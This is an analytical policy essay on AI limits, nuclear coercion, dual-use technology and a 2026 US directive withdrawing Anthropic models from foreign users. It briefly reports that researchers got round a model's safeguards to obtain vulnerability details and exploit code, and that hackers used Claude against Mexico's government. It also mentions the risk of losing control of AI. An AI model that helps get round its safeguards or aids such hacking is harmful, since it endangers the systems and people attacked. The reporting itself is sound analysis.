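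The Red Cross proposal suits these different situations better than a complete ban, since it could allow drones that attack tanks or shoot down other drones on their own. It would give states that fear militias a rule against weapons that hunt people, while letting states that fear invasion keep more of their defence. Ukraine could hardly accept even these limits while Russia, which opposed binding rules in Geneva, is not bound by them.

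## Coercion by neighbours and by holders

A state can benefit from drones and hacking tools without using them, because it can coerce other states, meaning it can threaten to hurt them unless they behave as it wants. Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, distinguish two forms of coercion. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop the target from doing something, such as invading. Compellence is a threat meant to make the target do something it would otherwise refuse, such as handing over a province. The economist Thomas Schelling, who coined the term "compellence", thought it was harder than deterrence, and later studies support this.

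A weak state mostly fears compellence, the use of threats to force it to change its behaviour. The nuclear argument assumes that a neighbour's weapon is more dangerous than distant arsenals, and that the nuclear states do not exploit their monopoly more than neighbours would have exploited weapons of their own. Both assumptions depend on how well compellence works.

### How well nuclear threats have worked

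In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann tested whether nuclear weapons help a state coerce others. They extended the work in a 2017 book, whose chapter *Standoffs* sets out the method. They used Sechser's list of 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which a state demanded a change and threatened force to get it. Some threats came from several states together, so the list contains 242 pairs of threatener and target. A threat counts as a success only if the target met every demand and the threatener used no force. The 1990 demand that Iraq leave Kuwait therefore counts as a failure, even though the coalition won the war that followed.

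| Success rate | States with nuclear weapons | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| All threats | 20% | 32% |
| Only the threatener has nuclear weapons | 16% | 33% |
| Statistical estimate, other factors equal | 29% | 41% |
| The same estimate, for targets without nuclear weapons | 24% | 40% |
| Concessions won in territorial disputes, 1919–1995 | 35% | 36% |

The estimates account for differences in conventional forces, stakes and the history between the two states. The gap between 29% and 41% is not statistically significant, so the results are better read as evidence that nuclear weapons do not help than that they hurt. The last row comes from the book's separate analysis of 348 territorial disputes, as summarised by the nuclear policy scholar Perkovich in *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (2017).

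Sechser and Fuhrmann explain the failures by arguing that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to the demands. A nuclear strike cannot free hostages or occupy a province, and it would bring sanctions, isolation and new enemies. The state making the demand has usually been living without what it wants, so its survival is rarely at stake. In 1968 the United States could not frighten North Korea into returning a captured ship, the *Pueblo*, because nobody believed the United States would destroy a country over a ship.

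Six of the failures on their list are South African threats against Mozambique, Lesotho, Botswana, Zimbabwe and Zambia in the 1980s. These are odd cases to include, because South Africa did not admit to having the bomb until 1993 and so can hardly have meant to frighten anyone with it. But leaving them out raises the nuclear success rate by only two or three percentage points.

In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same journal issue, Matthew Kroenig (2013) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more weapons was more likely to win. He argues that this side would suffer less in a nuclear war, so it is willing to run a greater risk of one.

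The two sides then criticised each other's methods on the politics blog Duck of Minerva. Kroenig objected that Sechser's data were new and untested and gave results that made no sense. In 10 of the 29 models in the article's appendix, nuclear weapons made a threat significantly less likely to succeed, and some models suggested that states with weaker armies also did better. Kroenig rejected the possible explanation that weak states make threats only when they expect to win. He also thought the article ignored brinkmanship, in which a state lets the danger of losing control rise until the other side gives way, rather than threatening a deliberate strike.

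Sechser and Fuhrmann replied that many of Kroenig's victories were cases of deterrence. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, for example, the United States sent ships to protect Taiwan, not to take anything from China. They added that the stronger side had won only 10 of the 20 crises, no better than a coin flip. That comparison is unfair to Kroenig, because the weaker side won only two and the other eight had no winner. The re-analysis of the data by Higgins et al. in *Survivability Not Superiority* seems more damaging. They called Kroenig's finding "extremely unrobust", because it disappears under other reasonable choices about coding and modelling.

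Both sides counted disputes involving nuclear-armed states, whether or not anyone mentioned the bomb. Downes and Glaser instead looked for demands backed by a nuclear threat and found only ten since 1945, about 30% of which succeeded. They consider three successes plausible: the American threat to Japan in 1945, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and a Soviet threat to China in 1969. They argue that threats can work when the target did not expect them, because it had not allowed for the weapon when it decided to stand firm.

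Concessions made without a public crisis are harder to count. Fanlo and Sukin (2023), in *The disadvantage of nuclear superiority*, argue that a vastly weaker state gives in before a crisis begins, unless giving in would also threaten its existence. Their cases are disputes between nuclear-armed states, but the reasoning should apply even more to a state without nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann tried to account for such concessions with a model that jointly estimates the chance of a threat and the chance that it succeeds, and their result held. Still, a small government that concedes after a private phone call leaves little evidence to include in a dataset.

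The evidence is fairly good that nuclear weapons add little to a state's ability to compel others, and weaker that they add nothing. Sechser and Fuhrmann found that threats had the lowest success rate when only one side had the bomb, which damages Waltz's claim that blackmail works best in that situation. One of Waltz's examples also looks doubtful, because Perkovich notes that Truman never made the threat that supposedly drove Soviet troops out of Iranian Azerbaijan in 1946.

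If Sechser and Fuhrmann are right, the nuclear holders could not do much with their monopoly. That supports the premise that leaving the bomb to them was safe, but it also weakens the premise about neighbours. Sechser and Fuhrmann conclude that fears of nuclear blackmail by Iran are at least somewhat overblown, and the same would apply to any neighbour with a new bomb. The remaining dangers from neighbours are war, accident, theft, and conventional attacks by a state that feels safe from retaliation. Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that Russia's conduct in Ukraine may be an example of such attacks.

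### Is AI easier to threaten with?

Nuclear threats are hard to believe because even the smallest nuclear attack is enormous. An attacker with good AI has milder options. It can shut down a port's customs software for an afternoon, then for a day. It can use surveillance to collect compromising material on a minister, or flood a country's social media with persuasive messages before an election and hint that more will follow. A supplier can delay an update or suspend an account and blame a technical fault.

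The obstacles that Sechser and Fuhrmann describe are smaller when the threat is small. An attacker gives up little by stopping a port for a day and would probably not face sanctions, especially if nobody can prove who did it. The threat can also be credible when the attacker's survival is not at stake, so a government that would never believe a nuclear threat over fishing rights might well believe a threat to stop a port. Weak states are also easier to hurt this way, since they install fixes late and have few people who can restore a broken system.

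Guilherme Schneider, a consultant on digital government, describes how an imported system can become a means of pressure in Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire*. In one scenario, a Latin American government under pressure over crime accepts a credit-backed deal for cameras, facial recognition and predictive policing software. Police work comes to depend on algorithms that a foreign vendor controls, and when citizens ask about false matches, officials learn that the code is a trade secret. Challenging the vendor would put the financing, technical support and updates at risk. Schneider expects similar trouble where foreign companies run the software for power grids, ports or the soy trade, because a diplomatic quarrel could interrupt the service. Schneider offers no case in which a supplier has used such a system to extract a concession.

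There are good reasons to doubt that small threats would work much better than big ones:

- A threat that is cheap to carry out is often cheap to put up with. A government may prefer a bad week at the port to giving up its fishing grounds for good.
- Being able to deny an attack helps someone who wants to do damage, but a blackmailer has to let the victim know whose demand to meet.
- The attacker can't be sure what a cyber attack will do, and showing the victim a weakness as proof gives the victim a chance to fix it. This matters less to a holder whose model finds flaws by the thousand, because it can afford to waste a few.
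- Targets adapt. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers, according to a July 2026 article from the Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge.

South Korea had an advanced chemical industry to build on, and most of the states Schneider worries about have no such industry. But there is little evidence of AI-enabled coercion even against weak states. The hackers who used Claude against Mexico's government stole data. American forces used frontier models to choose targets in Iran, and Iran was still fighting nine months later. These are cases of theft and war, and no government is publicly known to have given in to a threat that depended on AI. It may be too early to expect such a case, and victims have good reason to keep quiet.

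Cutting off a state's supplies has worked as coercion before. In January 1986 South Africa closed its border with Lesotho, a small country it surrounds completely. Within three weeks, soldiers had overthrown Lesotho's government, and the new rulers expelled members of the African National Congress, the movement that South Africa had been demanding its neighbours stop supporting. South Africa's armed threat the year before had failed. Lesotho had no other way to bring in goods, and a state that ran its ministries on one foreign company's AI would be in a similar but milder position.

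### Neighbours compared with distant powers

Of the 51 threats by nuclear states in *Standoffs*, 18 came from a state that shares a land border with its target, and none of those succeeded. The other 33 came mostly from the United States, Britain and France, and ten of them succeeded. These numbers are small, and the ten successes come from only seven crises, because allies often made a threat together. Two of the neighbours' threats also count as successes on a looser definition, because the target gave in after minor fighting.

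Distant powers got their way more often than neighbours, but neighbours did plenty of harm when their threats failed. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, and South African troops raided Botswana's capital in 1985. A neighbour usually wants something that the target badly wants to keep, such as land or the right to shelter a rebel movement, and such quarrels can easily end in violence. A distant power more often wants a change of policy, which a government can make without losing the country.

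AI would give neighbours cheaper ways of hurting each other, but it would probably not change what they quarrel about. Many of these methods use open models or older software, which limits on frontier AI delay by months at most. A holder of frontier AI has better tools and can also cut off chips, cloud computing and the models themselves. A neighbour without frontier AI cannot, though it may still control a road, a river or a gas pipeline.

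### Leicht's argument about leverage

Anton Leicht, the Carnegie Endowment fellow who argued that national defence needs AI as good as the adversary's, expects the holders' economic power to matter most. His reason, given in an interview with Tom Reed recorded on 19 June 2026, is that countries that build no frontier models will by default take on the risks of AI and receive few of its benefits.

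Leicht argues that AI could turn a short research lead into a growing one. If American researchers discover a new material a few months before Europeans do, the lead hardly matters while a product takes two years to reach the market. But AI could speed up design, testing and manufacturing enough for those months to matter. The leading country would then sell its product first, learn from how well it worked and start on the next version while the others were still working on the last one. It could also patent discoveries before anyone else made them. After many rounds, the other countries would end up as customers whose work the leader hardly needs.

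A country in that position has nothing to withhold when the leader makes a demand. Reed says in the introduction to the interview that the dominant power may want land, a military base or a resource, and that a country without economic leverage could do very little about it. Such a demand is plausible, since in 2025 Donald Trump pressed Denmark, an American ally, to give up Greenland. Denmark refused.

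Leicht also describes how the United States could punish countries that tried to end their dependence on American AI. He puts the cost of a joint frontier model for a group of allied democracies at roughly $500 billion over four years and doubts that any treasury would pay its share. If the allies did try, Washington could impose tariffs, reduce intelligence sharing or weaken its support for European security. It could also refuse them chips and the AI tools that programmers now rely on. The project would need about 3 million advanced chips, and Leicht thinks the US government, which had just withdrawn Anthropic's newest models from foreign users, would be very unlikely to allow the sale.

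Most of these means of pressure already exist, so the argument mainly requires the weaker country to lose its ability to retaliate. The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. North Korea, Iran and Afghanistan had very little economic leverage over the United States and still refused its demands, though some of them suffered terribly for refusing. But those demands came with military threats, whereas Leicht mostly describes a withdrawal of goods and services, which is closer to what happened to Lesotho.

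Lesotho had only one country to buy through, whereas most states without frontier AI can still choose between American and Chinese suppliers or run an open model themselves. Each alternative weakens threats to cut off supply. A club limit that bans strong open models removes one of these alternatives, which makes Leicht's prediction more likely to come true. Countries that make something the AI industry needs are the least exposed. Leicht's preferred policy is for Europe, Japan and South Korea to control more of these bottlenecks, but that doesn't help countries that make nothing the industry needs.

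### A lead that outgrows deterrence

Some writers expect a holder of frontier AI to gain far more than bargaining power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure other countries, describes a "decisive strategic advantage" as the ability to secure preferred outcomes across every lever of power and to keep that position indefinitely. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a state that achieved this through superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) could take the world "from anarchy to hierarchy", where anarchy means that states have no authority above them.

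*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) traces much of the case to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and to *Superintelligence Strategy*. Aschenbrenner argued that if AI starts to improve itself quickly, a lead of only a few months could mean having vastly superhuman systems while rivals have human-level ones, and that the resulting military advantage would be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a state that alone has superintelligence to the Spanish conquerors who faced the Aztecs.

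The scenario needs several things to happen together. Progress has to speed up so sharply that a small lead grows. The leader has to protect its models from spies and imitators. It also has to turn software into weapons quickly enough that its rivals do not attack first, which is difficult because factories take years to build. And it has to keep control of a system much more capable than its own staff. *Triple Risk* warns that humanity could lose control of AI altogether in an arms race.

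Rivals have kept within a measured four to seven months of the frontier even without the best chips, which for now counts against the idea that a leader could pull far ahead. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* suggests that competition at the frontier matters less to many countries as long as open models and fast followers stay competitive. The *Triple Risk* paper also acknowledges that superintelligence might develop slowly, which would give states time to adapt. But a steady lag today is weak evidence about a period of AI self-improvement that has yet to begin in earnest, and a lag of a few months would matter much more if progress became several times faster.

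A state without nuclear weapons already cannot resist a great power by force, but the chance that another power will object gives it some protection. It would lose that protection if one power gained a decisive advantage, because no other power could then object. Downes and Glaser's cases suggest that threats also work better when the target has not had time to allow for a new weapon, and a few secretive developers are more likely than many open ones to surprise other states with one.

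Even a small chance that a holder will dominate a state permanently can outweigh the benefits of a limit. In the invented example, State A feared 10 units of harm from its neighbour B over a year, and a limit would add 2 units of harm from the holder C and cost A 2 units in defence and income. If A counts permanent domination by C as 200 units, the 2 units of harm from C equal an extra 1% chance of domination. If the limit instead raises that chance by 3 percentage points, the added harm from C is 6 units and A's total loss is 8. Without the limit, B would still have to wait four months to download the capability, and would do A 6.7 of the 10 units of harm in the other eight. Even a limit that kept the capability from B all year could therefore spare A no more than 6.7 units, which is less than the 8 it would lose. The 3-point figure is a guess, as any such number would be, and A's decision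 depends on it more than on anything else in the example. A ceiling avoids most of the problem because it also holds C back.

### Where the neighbour is the larger threat

A neighbour is a larger threat to a state than the holders of frontier AI are when it actively claims the state's territory or arms rebels inside it, and no holder wants much from the state. Ukraine clearly meets the first condition, since Russia occupies part of the country. Russia is also well behind the frontier, so limits that keep it there have some value for Ukraine. States whose neighbours support militias are in a similar position, though much of the threat to them comes from cheap drones and rifles, which the limits don't cover.

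Taiwan, Vietnam and Mexico each neighbour a holder, so they have more to gain from a ceiling, or from access to the rival holder's models, than from a club limit.

Ireland, New Zealand and Denmark have no hostile state next door. The main danger to them is that a holder will press them for concessions or withdraw a service. Limiting frontier AI to a few developers strengthens that holder and gives these states little security in return. Britain is in roughly the same position, though its defence ministry might disagree because of the threat from Russian submarines and hackers.

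Many of the states most afraid of a neighbour depend on a holder for protection. Ukraine relies on American intelligence, and South Korea relies on American troops to deter North Korea. Leicht lists intelligence sharing over Ukraine among the things Washington could use as leverage in an unrelated dispute about AI. A state finds it harder to refuse the holder when its neighbour is more dangerous, so the states that gain most from keeping frontier AI away from their neighbours are often least able to object to what the holder asks in exchange.

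## Civilian value and dual use: what a state would give up

Under a limit on frontier AI, a state can also lose the benefits its hospitals, companies and ministries would have gained from better models. The nuclear argument depends on the state giving up little or being compensated by others. That was fairly safe to assume for nuclear weapons, because a government could renounce them and keep its nuclear power stations.

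A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Uranium, for example, can fuel power plants or nuclear weapons. Under a limit on such a technology, a state gives up little if the rules can separate the two uses, and a lot if they can't.

### How inspectors separate reactors from bombs

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share. Most power stations need fuel with 3% to 5%, and weapons usually need about 90%. Inspectors count uranium at 20% or above as highly enriched.

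Inspectors can measure these levels. States without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which weighs and samples it, seals containers and installs cameras. The agency assumes that a state might make a bomb from 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or from 8 kilograms of plutonium, and it tries to detect the loss of that much in time for other governments to react.

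Article IV lets states run quite advanced plants under inspection, as Japan, Germany and the Netherlands do when they enrich uranium commercially. But most of the work of enriching uranium for weapons happens at the low levels. A plant that has made 4.5% fuel from natural uranium has done about three-quarters of the work needed for weapons material, and one that has reached 20% has done about nine-tenths. So inspectors can confirm that a plant is peaceful today, but its owner could still turn it to weapons quite quickly.

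Renouncing nuclear weapons cost most states little income, because a weapons programme uses up money and engineers and produces nothing to sell. A state that signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty could still buy reactors, use isotopes in its hospitals and train physicists.

### Atoms for Peace

President Dwight Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology in a speech to the UN General Assembly in December 1953. Under the programme that followed, Atoms for Peace, the United States supplied research reactors, fuel and training to dozens of countries that promised to use them peacefully. This was real compensation for a country that could not have built a reactor alone.

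Some civilian nuclear aid contributed to weapons programmes. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. Political scientists disagree about how typical this was. Matthew Fuhrmann argued in 2009 that countries that received more civilian nuclear aid were more likely to pursue the bomb, especially if they then faced a security crisis. Nicholas Miller argued in 2017 that nuclear energy programmes rarely lead to weapons because, although they give a state useful skills, they also make a secret weapons effort easier to notice and give the state more to lose from sanctions. Both may be right, since Fuhrmann counted many kinds of aid, including training and research reactors, while Miller looked at power programmes, which usually tie a country more closely to foreign suppliers.

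Recipients had their own complaints. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, describes a system in which the United States decided who could have nuclear knowledge and who would lose it. Pakistan spent decades under American sanctions aimed at its nuclear ambitions, and the essay concludes that expertise was "leased, with the lessor retaining the right of eviction". The complaint is a little unfair, because Pakistan was building a bomb and its neighbour India had good reason to want the sanctions. But a supplier that can cut off a state for breaking its promise can also do so for other reasons.

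### Why the line is harder to draw in AI

AI has no equivalent of the enrichment level that helps distinguish civilian uranium from weapons material. The same model weights can be used to answer a doctor's question, repair a port's software or attack it. The Polish researchers who found flaws in router software would ask a model nearly the same questions as a criminal who wants to break into those routers, but would use the answers differently.

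*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025) argues against copying the nuclear rules, largely because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry. Nuclear power, by comparison, supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. Michael Horowitz directs a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and Lauren Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University. They expect most uses of AI to be commercial, or military but not weapons, such as software that helps officers make decisions. They accept that AI might make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction, but point out that having more physicists does too, and that doctorates aren't regulated as weapons.

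They also argue that a bomb's value is nearly all or nothing. Even an old, crude one changes how other states treat its owner, whereas AI becomes more useful by degrees. A state restricted to last year's model therefore gives up less, only the difference between that model and the best one. But a hostile neighbour under the same limit loses just as little, so the limit also protects the state less.

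Instead of a nuclear-style agency, Horowitz and Kahn would rely on standards and on the kind of bodies that regulate medicines, aviation and telecommunications. That makes sense for a diagnostic tool or a system that approves loans, but it does little against a neighbour's hackers, who would not submit to such regulation. Their article mainly discusses the danger that AI could help people make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It barely mentions hacking, where the evidence is now much stronger. They argue convincingly that states would give up more under a broad AI limit than under a nuclear one, but their alternative addresses a different set of risks.

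### Refusals, vetted customers and separate versions

Developers can still separate some uses. They can train a model to refuse certain requests, check who a customer is before allowing wider use, or sell different versions to different customers. Anthropic does all of this to some extent. It puts filters on its ordinary Claude models and vets who can use the stronger Mythos 5.1.

A hospital doesn't need Mythos 5.1 to summarise patient records, nor does an exporter need it to translate contracts. A state without access therefore keeps most of AI's civilian value and mainly loses a tool for its own defenders.

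A model that runs on its developer's computers is a bit like a reactor under inspection, because the developer can look for misuse and close an account. But the developer also sells the model, while the nuclear agency belongs to its member states, including those it inspects. A ministry that uses a foreign model may expose its plans and weaknesses to a company that must obey another government.

The separation is also incomplete. Much of what the Russian freelancers needed for their drone swarm was ordinary programming, which a filter on hacking would not block. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, neither refusals nor customer checks work.

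### Price and terms under a club limit

A club limit need not take civilian AI away from anyone. The members could sell their models to every country and stop others only from training rival models. Customers would then face higher prices and worse terms.

The OECD notes that forecasts of large productivity gains assume broad access to powerful and affordable tools. Such access depends on competition and on how cheaply customers can switch. Companies currently compete heavily, but there is little competition between countries. Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of percentage shares, so that a monopoly scores 10,000 and two equal rivals score 5,000. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, the market for frontier models, measured by the number each developer releases, scored about 490 in 2025. Grouped by country,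 it scored about 5,539 in 2026, because almost all the models are American or Chinese.

If a limit left five to ten developers, as Belfield suggested, and they were equal in size, the score by company would rise to between 1,000 and 2,000. That is still far from a monopoly, but customers would have fewer developers to switch to if prices rose. A ban on strong open models would probably affect prices more because it would remove the cheapest alternative.

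Countries that buy AI from abroad already accept their suppliers' terms. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses Spain and Chile as examples of countries that can adopt AI actively and govern it competently while depending on foreign chips, cloud services and frontier models. Limiting frontier AI to a few developers would make that dependence harder to escape.

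The holders do offer something in return. Washington wants partners to buy a complete set of American AI technology, subject to US export controls. According to the Express Tribune essay, China's president, Xi Jinping, launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members in July 2026 and promised developing countries 5,000 places in training courses and seminars over five years. Spread over a hundred countries, that would be ten places a year each, a much smaller benefit than a research reactor.

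### Two estimates of the loss

Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, estimated what restricted access would cost poorer countries. Their working paper for the International Monetary Fund starts from a benchmark productivity gain and adjusts it for each region:

gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) / (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access

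Exposure is the share of jobs that AI could strongly affect. Preparedness is an index of digital networks, skills, innovation and laws. Access is 1 for a region that can get AI technology freely and 0.5 for one that faces restrictions.

In the emerging economies of Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, exposure is 0.46 and preparedness 0.50 for non-tradable industries (mostly services and construction), compared with 0.67 and 0.77 in the United States. These industries would get about 45% of the American gain with full access, and about 22% if access were halved. Most of the gap with the United States under halved access would therefore exist without any restriction.

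In the paper's optimistic case, AI raises GDP over ten years by 5.4% in the United States, 3.2% in that group of emerging economies and 2.7% in low-income countries. Halving access for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China reduces their gain by about one percentage point on average. In the pessimistic case all the gains are about a third as large, so the loss from halved access would presumably be about a third of a point.

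The economists chose 0.5 as a scenario and did not derive it from any particular policy. They also assumed that all rich countries keep full access, so the result does not apply to Denmark or New Zealand. If halved access reduced Europe's expected 4.4% gain by the same proportion as it reduced the emerging economies' gain, Europe would lose about 1.5 percentage points.

Poor countries could recover some of the loss through better preparation, which a fund for training and networks would pay for. In another scenario, low-income countries match the best-prepared among them, which raises their preparedness index from 0.38 to 0.48. Under the formula, a country that did this with half the access would still get only about 63% of the productivity gain it would get with full access and no extra preparation.

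The other estimate comes from *Global Reallocation of Capital in the Era of Geo-Economic Fragmentation and Artificial Intelligence* (Toledo and Montes-Rojas, 2026), which models a world where political tension between blocs makes it more expensive to invest across borders, including in data centres and chips. It measures the effect as a change in what households can consume over their lifetimes. The table shows the case in which AI mostly replaces workers. The model uses Mexico's political distance from each bloc to represent a connector, a country on fairly good terms with both.

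| Economy | Moderate tension | Intermediate tension | Extreme tension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead in AI | −0.21% | −0.57% | −1.86% |
| Behind in AI | −1.35% | −2.92% | −6.48% |
| Connector | +0.51% | +0.72% | +0.08% |

The economy behind in AI loses more because it depends more on foreign capital and technology to catch up, and because its companies can borrow only up to half the value of their capital, compared with three-quarters in the leading economy. The larger loss partly follows from the model's assumptions. When both economies had the same borrowing limit and the same reliance on AI, both lost 0.42% in the case with moderate tension and AI that complements workers.

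The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. With the values Toledo and Montes-Rojas estimate, their formula makes the barrier to investment only about 3% higher under extreme tension than under moderate tension, but they describe it as nearly four times as high. They attribute only about 38% of the total loss to AI. They also model a split between blocs, which a club limit might not cause. A club that included both the United States and China and sold to everyone could even reduce the tension.

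The gain for connectors seems plausible, because *AI in a Fragmenting World* (Eichengreen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also finds that countries that keep trade and technology links with several partners can do better than they would in a world without blocs. But not every country can do this. Ukraine can hardly balance its American links with Chinese ones while it depends on American intelligence, and a holder can demand that its customers choose sides.

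### What ceilings and access restrictions cost

A state loses little from a ceiling at first, because existing models stay in use and most organisations are still learning to use them. The IMF paper dates from April 2025, before today's leading models were released, so a state could probably achieve much of the gains the paper describes without any new models. The loss grows later, as people go without the medicines and cheaper services that better models might have provided.

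How much a poor state would lose depends on whether those gains would have reached it. Income per person in Britain was about five times as high as in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as high today, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The technology of the Industrial Revolution spread very slowly, for many reasons besides restrictions. White House economists predicted in January 2026 that AI would also widen the gap between countries, with the United States gaining most on current trends, according to CADE Project's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* (2026). If they are right, the leading economy would lose more from a ceiling than the others would. That may reassure a government worried about its relative power, but patients who needed the medicines would still go without them.

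The cost of an access restriction depends mostly on the alternatives. A state that falls back on open models is roughly half a year behind the frontier. Europe's expected gain of 4.4% over ten years is about 0.44 points a year, so a steady half-year lag would leave it about 0.2% poorer than with frontier access, assuming output rises in step with model quality. A sudden interruption could cost much more for a while, and a state without a good open model would lose far more than 0.2%.

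### From lost income to lost security

Lost income reduces security partly through the budget. Take a state with an economy of $100 billion that collects 20% of it in tax and spends 2% on defence. If a limit makes the economy 1% smaller, the state loses $200 million in revenue. If the government spreads the cut evenly across its budget, defence loses $20 million, or 1%. If it takes the whole cut from defence to protect pensions and schools, defence loses 10%. The effect on the armed forces therefore depends on what else the government is willing to cut.

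The effect on the state's security also depends on how the limit affects its neighbour. If the limit slows both economies equally, the balance between their armies hardly changes. The balance shifts if the neighbour is a connector that gains investment while the state loses it, or if a holder gives the neighbour better terms.

The effect on skills is harder to measure and probably lasts longer. Ukraine could build millions of drones partly because it already had so many engineers. People who can defend a hospital's network usually learn by working with modern systems, often in private companies. A country whose companies get good AI late will train fewer of these people and may lose some to better jobs abroad. A poor state may lose less income than Europe from a limit because fewer of its jobs suit AI, but it may still lose more security because it has few such people to begin with.

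## Dependence on models that a foreign government can withdraw

A limit on frontier AI can cost a state a little income every year. It can also leave the state with a supplier that can cut it off overnight. A state is dependent when its supplier can stop, alter or watch a service and the state can't replace that supplier before the loss does serious harm.

A buyer of frontier AI usually has no copy of the model, which runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can refuse further requests. Ordinary trade seldom creates this kind of dependence. A country that imports wheat keeps the grain it has already bought, and if one exporter refuses to sell, it can usually buy from another within weeks at a higher price.

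The developer can also change the service or read what passes through it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its filters sent requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older model, Opus 4.8, and told the user. The company also kept all traffic on the model for 30 days to look for misuse. There are good reasons for both measures, but a foreign ministry that drafted its negotiating positions with Fable 5 would have left a month of drafts on an American company's systems. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company plans to let business customers store this traffic on their own systems and run the monitoring there.

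How quickly a state can replace a model depends on what the model is used for. An exporter that uses a model to translate contracts can switch to another the same afternoon. A hospital that has connected a model to its patient records and tested it for safety may need months.

### The directive of 12 June 2026

The clearest case so far lasted less than three weeks.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
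| 2 June | President Trump signs an order inviting developers to show the government their strongest models up to 30 days before release. |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected defenders. |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals. Anthropic switches them off for everyone. |
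| 26 June | Commerce lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI gives GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request. |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws its controls on both Anthropic models. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

ASPI's *US export control on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) puts the launch two days before the order, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) dates it to Tuesday 9 June, three days before the order.

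According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government ordered the company to suspend access to the models for foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and gave no details of the security concern. The order took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, Americans lost access too. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. ASPI thinks it was the first time Washington had applied export controls to the use of a frontier model rather than to the chips that run it.

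Anthropic and the US government disagreed about whether the danger was real. Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards that made it point out software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said this exposed hacking capabilities on the level of Mythos, and that officials had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could do everything described in the Amazon report. The company had an interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order took a service away from America's allies without keeping any hacking capability from its adversaries.

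Few users can have suffered much, because hardly anyone had come to rely on Fable 5 in its first three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how much harm a long interruption would do, but much better evidence about how fast a state with frontier AI can withdraw access and how little its allies can do about it.

Reports also differed on whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted after 30 June. The Commerce Department ended the controls on both models and told Anthropic by letter that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But Anthropic had limited Mythos 5 to Project Glasswing partners from the first day. By the end of June only American organisations had regained access, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic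 to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Anthropic was still working with the government on access for the foreign partners.

After the legal ban ended, foreign defenders did not immediately get the model back, and in September they still had no access to its successor, Mythos 5.1. By late November, security teams could apply for a newer version, Mythos 5.2, through a verification programme.

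The ban could also return. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department might reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on rules for later models. Foreign users' access now depends on this agreement, although they had no part in it.

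The government limited the release of GPT-5.6 without issuing an order. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) says that the government barred OpenAI from releasing the model publicly, but OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a request. OpenAI complied by starting with a few partners and telling the government who they were. The Stack, citing Bloomberg, reports that there were 20. OpenAI objected that such a process, if it became permanent, would keep the best tools from defenders and "global partners" who need them. The government later lifted this restriction too. An ally would find such a request harder to contest than an order, because there is no legal document to challenge.

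### What the allies wanted

The European Union lost its new offer of access to Mythos within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared reliance on a few advanced models to the weaknesses that the 2008 financial crisis exposed. The European Commission asked that any emergency measures not discriminate against partners. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch", and others wanted more support for Mistral. Britain denied asking for an exemption, and the US administration reportedly did not intend to give one to any G7 ally.

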